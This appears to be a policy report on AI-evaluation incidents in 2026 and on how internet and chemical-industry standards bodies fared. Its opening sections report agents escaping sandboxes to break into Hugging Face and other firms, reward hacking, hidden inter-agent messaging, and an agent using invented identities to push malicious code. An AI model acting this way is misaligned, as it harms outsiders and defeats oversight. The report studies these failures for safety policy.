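# What the history of industry standards bodies predicts for shared safety practices in AI evaluations

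## High-risk AI evaluations, what went wrong in 2026, and the ideas needed

A high-risk evaluation is a test that gives an AI model the chance to show dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, often with its safeguards reduced. AI companies, government institutes and specialist contractors run these tests on frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, to learn what a model could do if misused and what safeguards it needs before release. In 2026, models under test attacked real companies and people who had no part in the tests. The largest AI companies have since begun planning their own standards body, alongside a White House accord. A standards body is an organisation that writes shared technical or safety rules, with or without the power to enforce them. Internet engineers, chemical manufacturers, payment card companies, web browser makers, nuclear operators, stockbrokers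 and electricity companies have built such bodies, and some of their rules held much better than others. Their history is evidence about how well shared rules for AI tests would hold.

### Why testers take the safeguards off

Publicly released models usually come with filters, called classifiers, that block dangerous activity such as hacking. A test run with the filters on would mostly measure the filters. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, explained in its technical report on the first of the 2026 incidents to become public that it runs hacking tests without these filters to estimate a model's maximum ability and design safeguards to match.

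Many of these tests are games of capture the flag. Testers hide a piece of data, the flag, in a simulated network and tell the model to retrieve it. The model works as an agent, which means it takes many steps on its own, running programs and reading the results. It does this inside a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. Some testers also connect the sandbox to the internet, because human attackers use the internet. Irregular, a contractor that builds such tests, argued in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that controlled internet access is at times critical, because a scenario without it resembles a real attack less closely and so gives less warning of misuse after release.

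These tests are hazardous because they give a capable AI model orders to attack, working tools and long stretches of unsupervised time, while removing the filters that protect everyone else. If the sandbox leaks, or if testers have deliberately left a way out, the model may next attack a system that belongs to an outsider. But each connection that testers cut to contain the model makes the results a poorer guide to what a real attacker could do. Skipping the tests would only postpone the risk until the model is released.

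### The incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI was running an in-house test of several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that require a model to exploit software flaws. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but the agents reached the internet through an internal service that supplied software packages, then searched for solutions to their tasks. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production servers, reached credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, and the company connected it to the intrusion the next day.

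OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the conduct to four patterns: reward hacking (earning the reward for a task by a route its designers did not intend), persistence on tasks that looked impossible, unauthorised messages between agents, and the spread of goals from one agent to another. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves. Part of the break-in was unnecessary even for cheating, because most agents already had the flag. They carried on because they expected the grading program to check how they had found it, but OpenAI's version of the program did not.

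OpenAI's staff also had warnings. In late May, a team inside the company saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI took the damaged service offline and repaired it. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

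OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search its own records. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents, involving six of 141,006 evaluation runs. Four of the six affected the same organisation. In every case Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor the contractor that built the tests knew. So a model playing, for example, an employee who attacks a made-up company's private network could attack a real company's network instead. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler described the result as unauthorised access to the production infrastructure of three organisations.

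A fourth incident, which the first search had missed, came to light in August while Anthropic was assembling transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It had occurred in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The same contractor had built all four tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

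In July, Anthropic called the events an operational failure and denied that they were a failure of alignment, the degree to which a model reliably acts as its makers intend. In September it judged the models' conduct misaligned after all, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, by noze, called this a contradiction of the July account. The two explanations are compatible, though, since an open connection made the harm possible and the models then used it recklessly. A testing rule can close the connection but can't do much about the recklessness, which comes from training.

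The contractor was Irregular, based in Tel Aviv. It also operated the environments behind two further cases, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*. OpenAI reported one of them on 4 August. According to the software company Hexnode, the fictional target in a capture-the-flag exercise shared its name with a real website, and a configuration error had given the model internet access. The model attacked the real site and used credentials it found there. The other case involved Meta, which confirmed that an error by its evaluator had given its model Muse Spark 1.1 internet access and that the model had exploited a weakness at a company Meta did not name. The news site The Information reported that the model had also altered that company's internal systems, but Meta had not confirmed this when ComplexDiscovery wrote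 in August. An Irregular spokesperson attributed the Meta case to the same fault as Anthropic's.

Irregular had no part in the Hugging Face break-in, so one careless contractor does not explain every failure in 2026. But that contractor's faults affected the tests of three competing companies, and a rule that bound only AI developers would not have covered the contractor, whose settings were wrong.

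The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests frontier models, had meanwhile found an incident of its own, in which no agent broke out of the sandbox. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. AISI had switched off the filters and deliberately left the internet open so that the agents could download tools. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts such actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about one in five.

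In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and the maintainer refused. AISI found that no harm resulted, but it admitted that several cases had come close to causing harm and that preventing it had depended on human vigilance.

AISI blamed several things. The task was hard, and in some runs the prompt wrongly implied that no permitted route to the flag existed, though agents also overstepped in runs with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. The conduct began on 25 July, but AISI had no monitoring designed to follow tests as they ran, so it went undetected until a general security alarm on 28 July. Staff shut everything down within an hour of the alert. AISI said it had accepted the risk of open internet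 access with earlier, weaker models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

AISI's case therefore differs in kind from the others. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) makes the same distinction. At OpenAI, agents broke through a barrier, and in Irregular's environments, a barrier that everyone assumed was there was missing. Both were failures of isolation, and stronger barriers, with a check that they were in place, would have prevented the harm. At AISI, the agents went out of scope using access that AISI had given them, so a stronger sandbox would not have helped. Limiting which sites the agents could reach, or having someone watch them, could have helped.

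AISI's later research gives reason to doubt the easier remedy of instructing a model to leave real people alone. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. AISI (2026) therefore holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

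### AISI's pause and its three changes

After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests and committed to three changes before restarting them. It would require staff to justify internet connections, which they had previously granted by default. It would monitor tests live so that it could flag or block actions as they happened. It would also redesign the tests on the assumption that a capable model may overstep, and add checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped with the work. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, had already warned that detecting trouble after the fact "will not be enough".

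AISI announced on 1 October 2026, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, that it had made the three changes and could resume most of its evaluations. It described this as the end of a first phase, with work still to do. Reuters had reported on 31 August that Anthropic had already restarted outside hacking tests of unreleased models, with new safeguards, after pausing them for "several weeks" and briefly halting its internal ones.

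### What a shared protocol would have to cover

Evaluation safety practices are rules for running high-risk evaluations without harm to outsiders. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) invites developers to help work out common practice that could later inform formal standards, and AISI adds that it does not seek to mandate anything. Going by the incidents, a shared protocol would need clauses on at least these matters:

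- Isolation: how testers separate the test machines from the internet and from their own internal networks, and who confirms before a run that the separation is real. Irregular's clients relied on an assumption.
- Internet access: who may grant it, for what reason, and to which sites. Loose permissions can spoil a result even when nobody gets hurt. Testers of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, left one code-sharing site reachable, and the model fetched the answer key from it.
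- Safeguard settings: which filters testers may switch off, who approves this, and who may use a model in that state.
- Task design: whether a permitted solution exists, what the model may not touch, and whether any fictional target shares its name with a real one.
- Live monitoring: who or what watches a run, and whether the watcher can block an action.
- Stopping rules: which signs oblige staff to halt a test, and who may restart it. OpenAI's staff had an alert on 27 June and discretion to carry on.
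- Incident reports: how soon a tester must tell the people affected, other testers and the public. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the time of its first disclosure had noticed the intrusion, so without a report they might never have known.
- Records: which logs testers keep, for how long, and how they search them for incidents that nobody caught at the time.
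- Contractors: whether the same duties bind outside firms, and who answers for damage. The contracts behind the 2026 tests are not public.

### Terms for judging a standards body

Most of these clauses would require the tester to spend more money or time, or to accept a less realistic test, while much of the benefit would go to others. Hugging Face had no say in the test that reached it. Damage that falls on people other than the firm that caused it is external harm, as when a restaurant pours cooking fat down the drain and the cellar next door floods. A firm that doesn't bear all the harm from its carelessness has too little reason to be careful, and common rules are one way to give it a reason.

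Signing up to a standard is easy, so much depends on compliance verification, which means checking whether a firm does what the standard requires through self-reports, audits, inspections or public records. For example, a restaurant's own hygiene form and an inspector's check of its kitchen both count as verification, but the inspector is harder to fool.

A body that writes or enforces rules may be captured, meaning that it comes to favour the interests of those it is supposed to restrain. For example, a residents' parking committee run by families with two cars will tend to conclude that second cars are not a problem. The risk is clear in a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes rules for its members, disciplines those who break them and usually depends on membership fees. Government agencies can be captured too.

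Outside pressure can make up for some of this. It may come from a gatekeeper, a firm or group that controls access to a market and can make a standard a condition of entry. For example, a shopping centre that lets units only to shops with fire insurance will have insured shops even if the law doesn't require insurance. Pressure may also come from a public backstop, a government agency that can approve, reject, order or enforce a private body's rules. A swimming club, for instance, writes its own pool rules knowing that the council can close the pool.

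## The IETF: internet standards that nobody is forced to adopt

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), founded in 1986, writes the technical standards that let computers on different networks exchange data. The IETF's introduction to its work describes these standards as voluntary and says the organisation does not "control, or even patrol, the Internet". Most connected devices follow its core standards anyway. This is the most encouraging precedent for anyone who hopes that AI companies will keep to shared testing rules without outside pressure, so it matters why people follow some IETF standards and not others.

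### How a draft becomes a standard

The IETF's standards appear in a numbered series, the Requests for Comments (RFCs). The series is older than the IETF. It began in 1969 with ARPANET, the American research network that preceded the internet, according to Bradner (1996), in *The Internet Standards Process*. Bradner's document, also known as RFC 2026, sets out the route to a standard:

1. An author posts a draft online, where it must stay for at least two weeks before anyone can recommend it for approval. Usually a working group, a set of volunteers who deal with one subject, debates and rewrites it many times on a public mailing list.
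2. Once the group's chair finds "rough consensus", the group recommends the draft to an area director, who oversees the working groups in one field.
3. The Internet Engineering Steering Group announces a last call. Anyone may comment, for at least two weeks, or for four if the draft did not come from a working group.
4. The steering group decides. If it approves the draft, an editor publishes it as an RFC.

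A participant who thinks a working group ignored an objection or made a serious technical mistake can appeal, first to the chair and eventually to the Internet Architecture Board, whose decisions on technical merit are final.

Participants do not vote, and voting would be impractical because the IETF has no members. Resnick (2014) explains in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* that a chair's job is to look for unanswered objections. If a hundred people support a protocol and a few point out that it will congest the network, there is no consensus while their objection goes unanswered. Once the group has considered the objection and has good reasons to go ahead, the chair can declare rough consensus even if the objectors still disagree. At meetings, chairs sometimes ask people to hum for or against a proposal. Hums are hard to count, which suits their purpose of showing where to start the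 discussion.

The highest grade, Internet Standard, comes later. A draft revision of the rules, also titled *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), requires at least two independent implementations that work together and are in wide use. An Internet Standard therefore describes something that engineers have already built and adopted. The IETF usually publishes advice on how to run a network as a Best Current Practice (BCP). The process for a BCP ends when the steering group approves the text, and nobody has to show that operators follow it.

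### Why many of the standards enforce themselves

*A Mission Statement for the IETF* (Alvestrand, 2004) defines a standard as a description of how to do something that applies to anyone who claims to follow it. The IETF does not mandate or police its use. The benefit is interoperability, which means that products from different makers work together.

Companies follow internet standards without an inspector because their products have to work with other companies' products. A web browser and a web server, for example, have to agree on the exact form of the messages that open a connection. If a company ships a browser that gets them wrong, pages fail to load and its customers complain or leave. The company has a strong reason to fix the fault because it finds out almost immediately and is the one losing customers.

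This mechanism does not prevent harm to third parties. A network can endanger others and still exchange traffic with everyone, just as the AI tests of 2026 kept running while the models attacked outsiders. The IETF has also published rules for such problems, and researchers have measured how many networks follow them.

### Filters that protect other people's networks

Every packet of data carries its sender's address, which the sender can forge. Attackers use forged addresses to hide, or to send requests in a victim's name to thousands of servers, whose replies swamp the victim. BCP 38, which the IETF published in 2000, advises network operators to check the traffic leaving their networks and drop packets whose source address does not belong there. Operators pay for this filtering, but most of the benefit goes to people on other networks.

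*Source Address Validation Deployment Status* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) gives January 2026 results for 2,648 networks using IPv4, the older version of the internet's addressing system. Only 11.0% consistently filtered forged outgoing packets, and 85.8% showed no filtering. The true share that filter is probably higher, because one of the methods can detect networks that let forged packets out but not networks that block them. Among 481 networks using the newer system, IPv6, 80.5% filtered, but those results came only from test software running inside the networks, which depends largely on volunteers. People who install a security test may be on networks with unusually careful operators. An older estimate on the Internet Society's website (2013) was that about 25% of all networks allowed forgery.

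So nobody knows the precise share for the whole internet. The exact figure may not matter much to victims, because an attacker needs only a few unfiltered networks, according to the source of the 2013 estimate. A rule like this can fail to prevent the harm even when compliance is high.

Wang and colleagues also looked at filters on incoming traffic, which stop outsiders from posing as machines inside the network and so protect the operator who installs them. About a third of IPv4 networks had at least some of this filtering, compared with 14% for outgoing traffic. This fits the idea that operators protect themselves first, although the samples differ too much for a firm comparison. But about two thirds of networks lacked even the filter that would have protected them, so neglect must be part of the explanation.

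Voluntary initiatives and public embarrassment have done little to spread source-address filtering. Only 1.6% of networks take part in MANRS, an initiative for safer routing, and it recommends filtering to most participants but doesn't require it. CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, sends network operators a monthly list of networks from which it has received forged packets. In its *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Sep 2025* (2025), CAIDA detected no improvements in the United States and Canada that month. One network on the list, ACS-INTERNET, had first let a forged packet through in September 2016. CAIDA inferred in its *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Mar 2026* (2026) that ACS-INTERNET had fixed the problem on 12 March 2026, and that several other networks had also done so that month. Publicity may have helped, but it is a weak sanction, since ACS-INTERNET took more than nine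 years to fix the problem.

### Routing security and IPv6

Networks announce to each other which addresses they can reach, and for most of the internet's history they accepted these announcements without checking them. A network that announces someone else's addresses, by mistake or on purpose, can receive traffic meant for them. Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) lets the holder of a block of addresses sign a statement naming the network that may announce it. Other networks can then reject announcements that contradict the statement. Signing protects the signer's own addresses, so the incentive to adopt RPKI is stronger than for BCP 38, but signatures only help if other networks check them.

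Adoption has been much better too. On 1 May 2024, signed statements covered a majority of IPv4 routes for the first time (Madory, *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone*, 2024). By February 2026, 60.3% of routes were valid, according to *Routing security in APAC* (2026) by APNIC, the registry that hands out internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region. The latest count, which the network company Hurricane Electric made on 29 June, was 67.43% (Ipregistry, *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes, But Four Attack Classes Slip Right Past*, 2026).

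Gorman (2026), in *Routing Security Update*, a presentation for the North American registry, attributed the growth to education, outreach and "service provider requirements". If those requirements meant that providers demanded signatures from the networks they connect, the providers were acting as gatekeepers. The largest jump took only weeks and came from one central body, rather than from thousands of operators acting separately. From April, China's national registry published signed statements for the country's major internet providers, and coverage there rose from 4% to 81%, according to the network monitoring company Kentik. Coverage across the Asia-Pacific region rose from 55% to 77%.

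These percentages count signed routes, and it is harder to measure how many networks check the signatures. Enough do for signing mistakes to cause outages. Kentik recounts that a misconfiguration cut off all of North Korea while the country was signing its few routes. Signatures also show only which network may announce an address, so they don't prevent other kinds of routing attack, as Ipregistry warns in its title.

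IPv6 is a different test because most of its benefit was delayed and depended on others adopting it too. Engineers designed it in 1998 because IPv4 had too few addresses. But a device with only IPv6 can't communicate directly with one that has only IPv4, so early adopters had to run both systems and gained little. The need to interoperate usually pushes people to adopt the IETF's standards, but here it gave them a reason to keep using the old one.

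On 28 March 2026, 50.10% of Google's users reached it over IPv6, the first majority since Google began counting 18 years earlier (Ford, 2026, *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority*). The figure covers only people who use Google's services, and uptake varies greatly from place to place (APNIC, 2026, *Google hits 50% IPv6*). APNIC's own measurements put worldwide use at 43%, according to Tom's Hardware (2026), which attributes the growth to "force of necessity". Operators were running out of IPv4 addresses, and adopting IPv6 eventually served their own interests.

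A shortage of IPv4 addresses drove adoption of IPv6, and providers and a national registry drove adoption of RPKI. BCP 38 has had no comparable pressure behind it, and no gatekeeper to enforce it as browser makers later did for Certificate Transparency, the public logging of web certificates. After 26 years, its adoption still depends largely on operators' goodwill.

### How the banks took their request elsewhere

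The IETF faced the risk of capture over Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts web connections. In 2016 a working group was finishing version 1.3. Earlier versions had allowed RSA key exchange, in which a server relied on one long-lived private key. Anyone with a copy of that key could record the server's traffic and decrypt it, even years later. The working group removed this method and kept only methods in which the two sides create fresh keys for each connection and then discard them. These methods provide forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals the server's long-lived key still can't read old recordings.

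Many banks had built their monitoring on the old method, copying their own encrypted traffic to devices that held the private keys and could read it. In September 2016, Andrew Kennedy of BITS, the technology policy division of an American financial trade association, wrote to the working group on behalf of about 100 of the top 150 US financial companies. He asked the group to delay the last call until it had adopted a workable solution for the companies.

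His reasons were serious. The law required financial firms to store some employees' communications in a form that investigators could read. They also used decryption to detect fraud and intruders and to trace faults. Kennedy argued that monitoring software on every machine would be far harder to maintain, and that the employees being monitored could tamper with it.

Kenny (2016), a participant in the group, flatly said no and added, "You're a bit late to the party." The group was on its fifteenth draft, and the method had disappeared about a dozen drafts earlier.

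In July 2017, *Data Center use of Static Diffie-Hellman in TLS 1.3* (Green, Droms and colleagues, 2017) proposed another approach, in which a server would reuse a key that it was supposed to discard and share it with the monitoring devices. Users' software would not detect this. One co-author was Russ Housley, a former IETF chair whom Intellectual Property Watch (2018) described as a consultant for the financial service providers. Housley (2017) reported that the room was evenly split when the chairs asked for a hum on whether to work on the problem.

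Supporters returned in March 2018 with a version that both user and server would have to accept. According to the IETF's minutes (2018), one critic pointed out that it hadn't gone through the kind of formal security analysis that TLS 1.3 had. Another warned that governments might require operators to hand over keys. A third asked what the point was if browsers didn't want to implement it. The minutes record "no consensus to adopt" after another hum.

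ETSI, a European standards organisation with more than 850 member organisations, had been working on its own variant of the idea since 2017, according to the digital rights group EFF. ETSI published it in autumn 2018 as Enterprise TLS, or eTLS, and described it as "created by industry, for industry" (ETSI, 2018). ETSI argued that some operators need to decrypt traffic when they own both ends of a connection, and that its variant would let them do so without going back to older, less secure protocols. EFF replied that a company that controls its own servers can record data there instead. It also feared that public websites would adopt the weaker variant, on purpose or by accident, and expose their users.

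The IETF could do little except defend the name "TLS". In December 2018 two of its area directors complained, in an IETF statement (2018), that ETSI had earlier indicated it would not use that name for its own work. ETSI gave way and renamed the variant ETS but did not withdraw it. The directors also acknowledged that ordinary TLS 1.3 software can connect to a server that uses the variant. A server that reuses its keys works normally, so its users cannot tell from a successful connection that they have lost forward secrecy.

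### The limits of open participation

The IETF's procedure helps protect it against groups that try to win by numbers. Resnick imagines an engineer who loses an argument and gets a hundred colleagues, some of them from sales and marketing, to post messages of support. If the chair asks each of them for a new technical reason and none replies, the chair may declare rough consensus against all hundred. Similarly, the IETF did not count the number of banks behind BITS as an argument. The mailing lists and minutes are public, so outsiders can see who asked for what. But much depends on the chair's judgement, and Resnick wrote his document partly because the IETF was letting majorities win without considering the minority's concerns.

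The procedure does less to reduce the time and money needed to take part. Anyone can join a mailing list, but following one protocol through fifteen drafts takes a great deal of experts' time, and even an association of large banks missed the first dozen. Final decisions are supposed to be made on the lists, but an IETF blog post (2018) about the London meeting called in-person dialogue critical to finding consensus, and travelling to meetings several times a year is expensive.

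Participants in the IETF formally speak for themselves, but their employers often pay for their work. Alvestrand was at Cisco and Resnick at Qualcomm when they wrote the documents that explain the IETF's principles. A company that can spare ten engineers for several years can write more drafts and answer more objections than one that can spare nobody. A rule against deciding by headcount doesn't correct for this, because the engineers' arguments may be good. Large companies also decide what to build, and if browser makers refuse to implement a web feature, a working group has little reason to standardise it. Their reluctance helped protect users' privacy in the TLS dispute, but in another dispute their interests could work against privacy.

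Third parties who could be harmed are the least likely to take part, because they often don't know that a rule concerns them. Hugging Face would have been free to join an open body on AI testing before July 2026, but would have had little reason to send anyone.

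## Responsible Care: a chemical industry code without sanctions

Responsible Care is a code of conduct on safety and pollution that the chemical industry's trade associations run for their members. It began in Canada in the mid-1980s, and by 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of it. Like the IETF's advice on forged packets, it asks companies to pay for measures that mostly benefit outsiders. The American version had no independent inspectors for its first decade and a half. But American factories must report their toxic emissions to the government, so economists have been able to check whether members did better than non-members.

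### A reputation that companies share

On 3 December 1984, poisonous gas leaked from a Union Carbide factory in Bhopal, India. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) puts the death toll at between 3,000 and 10,000, and some estimates are higher. Union Carbide's chairman called the disaster an issue for the whole industry, and other companies had reason to agree. *Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004) describes a survey of public opinion that Dow Canada had carried out around its plants a few years earlier. People within six kilometres had opinions about Dow itself, but people further away judged Dow by the industry as a whole, so a competitor's accident could hurt Dow however well it ran its own plants.

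Barnett and King measured this effect in share prices. They took 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that had injured or killed someone, and calculated how far other chemical companies' shares departed from their expected value over the next five days. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3% of their share price. Between Bhopal and the start of the American programme, it cost them about 1.1%.

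Chemical companies shared a reputation, and any of them could damage it. A trade association was the natural body to protect it, but a strict code might have driven members away. The researcher Jennifer Nash points out that companies can get many of the benefits of an association's lobbying without joining. In her account, associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government distrust or consider inherently unsafe.

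The Canadian Chemical Producers' Association wrote a one-page statement of principles in 1979. Several members hesitated to sign it, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge would hold them to it after an accident. After Bhopal, the association made signing a condition of membership and went on to write detailed codes, hoping that voluntary action would forestall stricter regulation. Moffet and colleagues date the membership condition to 1984, although the launch of Responsible Care is usually dated to 1985. The American association, now the American Chemistry Council, followed in 1988, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014). Its members ratified the programme in October 1989, according to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000).

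### What members promised

American members accepted ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered relations with local communities, pollution, process safety, employees' health, distribution, and the handling of products by suppliers and customers. They required certain procedures but let companies set their own targets. The pollution code, for example, required an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not specify how large a reduction. King and Lenox observe that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

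Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association's policy allowed it to expel persistent offenders, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had never expelled anyone for breaking the code, partly because competition law limits how far rivals may punish one another. The association relied instead on offers of help and on embarrassment. Chief executives of leading companies could press those of slower companies at regional meetings. One board member called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". American nuclear operators also formed an industry body after an accident, but they gave it the job of inspecting them.

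The Canadian association was stricter. It introduced external verification in 1994, with local residents on the teams, and asked one company to leave for neglecting public outreach.

### Who joins when nobody checks

Suppose any restaurant can put a "clean kitchen" sticker in its window without an inspection. The sticker helps a restaurant with a filthy kitchen more than it helps a spotless one with loyal customers, because it hides what would otherwise drive customers away. Once customers realise this, they stop trusting the sticker, and the clean restaurants have even less reason to use it. A badge that nobody checks therefore tends to attract poor performers, who gain the most from it, a problem economists call adverse selection.

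A chemical company with a bad record could gain from Responsible Care in a similar way. King and Lenox argue that membership worked as a kind of insurance. After an accident, a member could cite its membership as evidence that it had followed accepted practice and took safety seriously.

King and Lenox drew 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from the government's Toxic Release Inventory for 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 were members of Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, and compared the prediction with its reported emissions.

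Membership was more likely among companies with higher emissions than predicted, companies in dirtier branches of the industry, large companies, and companies whose names business students recognised. Well-known companies had an honest reason to join, because they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

These results fit adverse selection but don't prove it. The code came with membership of an association founded in 1872, so many members in 1990 had presumably joined for other reasons. Companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 were dirtier than those that stayed out, but so were companies that left, and King and Lenox found no sign that polluters had rushed to join. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than others, which would make them look dirtier than they were. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox,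 2004), which draws on this work and on a 2003 study by Lenox and Nash, treats adverse selection as one of three problems for self-regulation, along with free riding and moral hazard, in which companies make less effort once they have joined.

### Members' pollution

King and Lenox found that Responsible Care members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members between 1990 and 1996. After the programme began, the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points in the rest of the industry and by about two among members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap in relative emissions was no longer statistically significant, because few companies had joined or left during the period. They were therefore more confident that the programme had not helped than that it had done harm.

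Toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half across the whole industry during the study period, so a fall in members' emissions is not by itself evidence that the code worked.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to account more thoroughly for companies choosing whether to join. They studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001, and looked for influences on a company's decision to join that would not directly affect pollution at the plant in question. In an example from their working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, local political pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join, and membership would then cover its Louisiana plant too. But that pressure shouldn't directly change the Louisiana plant's emissions, so the resulting differences in membership can help to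 isolate the programme's effect. The method would fail if Dow applied what it learned in New Jersey to the Louisiana plant.

They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase offset about four years of cuts. The exact size is uncertain, since the working paper, which used a smaller sample, found increases of 7–9% in air pollution relative to plant size, and only under some assumptions. Neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

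Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also doubted some of the data in King and Lenox's earlier study. King and Lenox had estimated each factory's size in earlier years from its reports of changes in output. These reports were so inconsistent that a plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might enter 0.8, 8 or 80. Even so, the two teams used different methods and neither found the benefit that the code promised.

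### Members' accidents

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a more favourable result on accidents in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, published in 2013. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a US national commission had recommended that offshore drillers copy Responsible Care, but according to the paper, nobody had yet tested whether it prevented accidents. They studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 companies between 1988 and 2001, and counted 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

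Members' plants had more accidents: 1.59 per 100 plants a year, against 1.12 at other plants. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argued that this was because the companies that joined were more dangerous to begin with. To correct for this, they used the share of a company's toxic releases made up of air pollutants it already had to cut by law. A company with a large share could join at little extra cost, and they saw no reason why the share should directly affect accidents. They estimated that members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year without the programme, and that membership had prevented 2.99 of them, or 69%.

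The evidence for this large effect is rather weak. The effect was statistically significant only at the 10% level, looser than the usual 5%, and the estimated effect on fatal accidents was not significant. When the economists instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, they found a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Li and colleagues applied a similar model to the years 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction. They suggest that the benefit may have been limited to the early years, or that the rest of the industry had caught up.

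If the early benefit was real, a code could have reduced accidents without reducing pollution because the two cost companies different amounts. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that managers can prevent many accidents by giving safety more attention, which an annual report signed by the chief executive encourages. Fewer accidents mean lower insurance and liability costs, and workers want a safe plant for their own reasons. Cutting emissions often requires expensive new equipment, and a company may save nothing by it if the law doesn't restrict the pollutant. The accident figures also cover harm at work, much of which the company pays for, whereas pollution does most of its harm outside the company. The network operators in the previous section similarly preferred measures that protected themselves.

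### The move to outside certification

In 1992 a campaign group, the Public Interest Research Group, telephoned 192 member facilities and asked nine questions about policies that members were supposed to make public. Li and colleagues report that 58% responded, and that only 17% of those, or about 19 facilities, answered every question. In 1996 the American association introduced reviews by people from other companies in the industry, but these reviewers did not audit companies or look for breaches of regulations. When the campaigners repeated their test in 1998, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to share the information.

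In June 2002, the association approved compulsory certification by independent third parties. From 2005, members had to seek certification, complete the first round by the end of 2007 and renew their certificates every three years. The studies may have contributed to the change. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal government report according to which his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving the programme. Li and colleagues add that regulation had caught up with the code and that some companies had begun to distance themselves from it.

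Researchers have found little sign that certification improved results. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used data on 1,136 facilities to compare changes at members' facilities after 2005 with changes elsewhere, and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

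Members knew from 2002 that certification was coming, so some may have improved before 2005, and a comparison that starts in 2005 could miss this. But the certifiers also checked management practices, and a company can have every procedure a code requires and still emit as much as before.

### The industry's defence

When Lenox presented his findings again in 2002, Yosie, an industry representative, replied that the association had replaced its old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification. He also pointed out that the World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg had recognised Responsible Care, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

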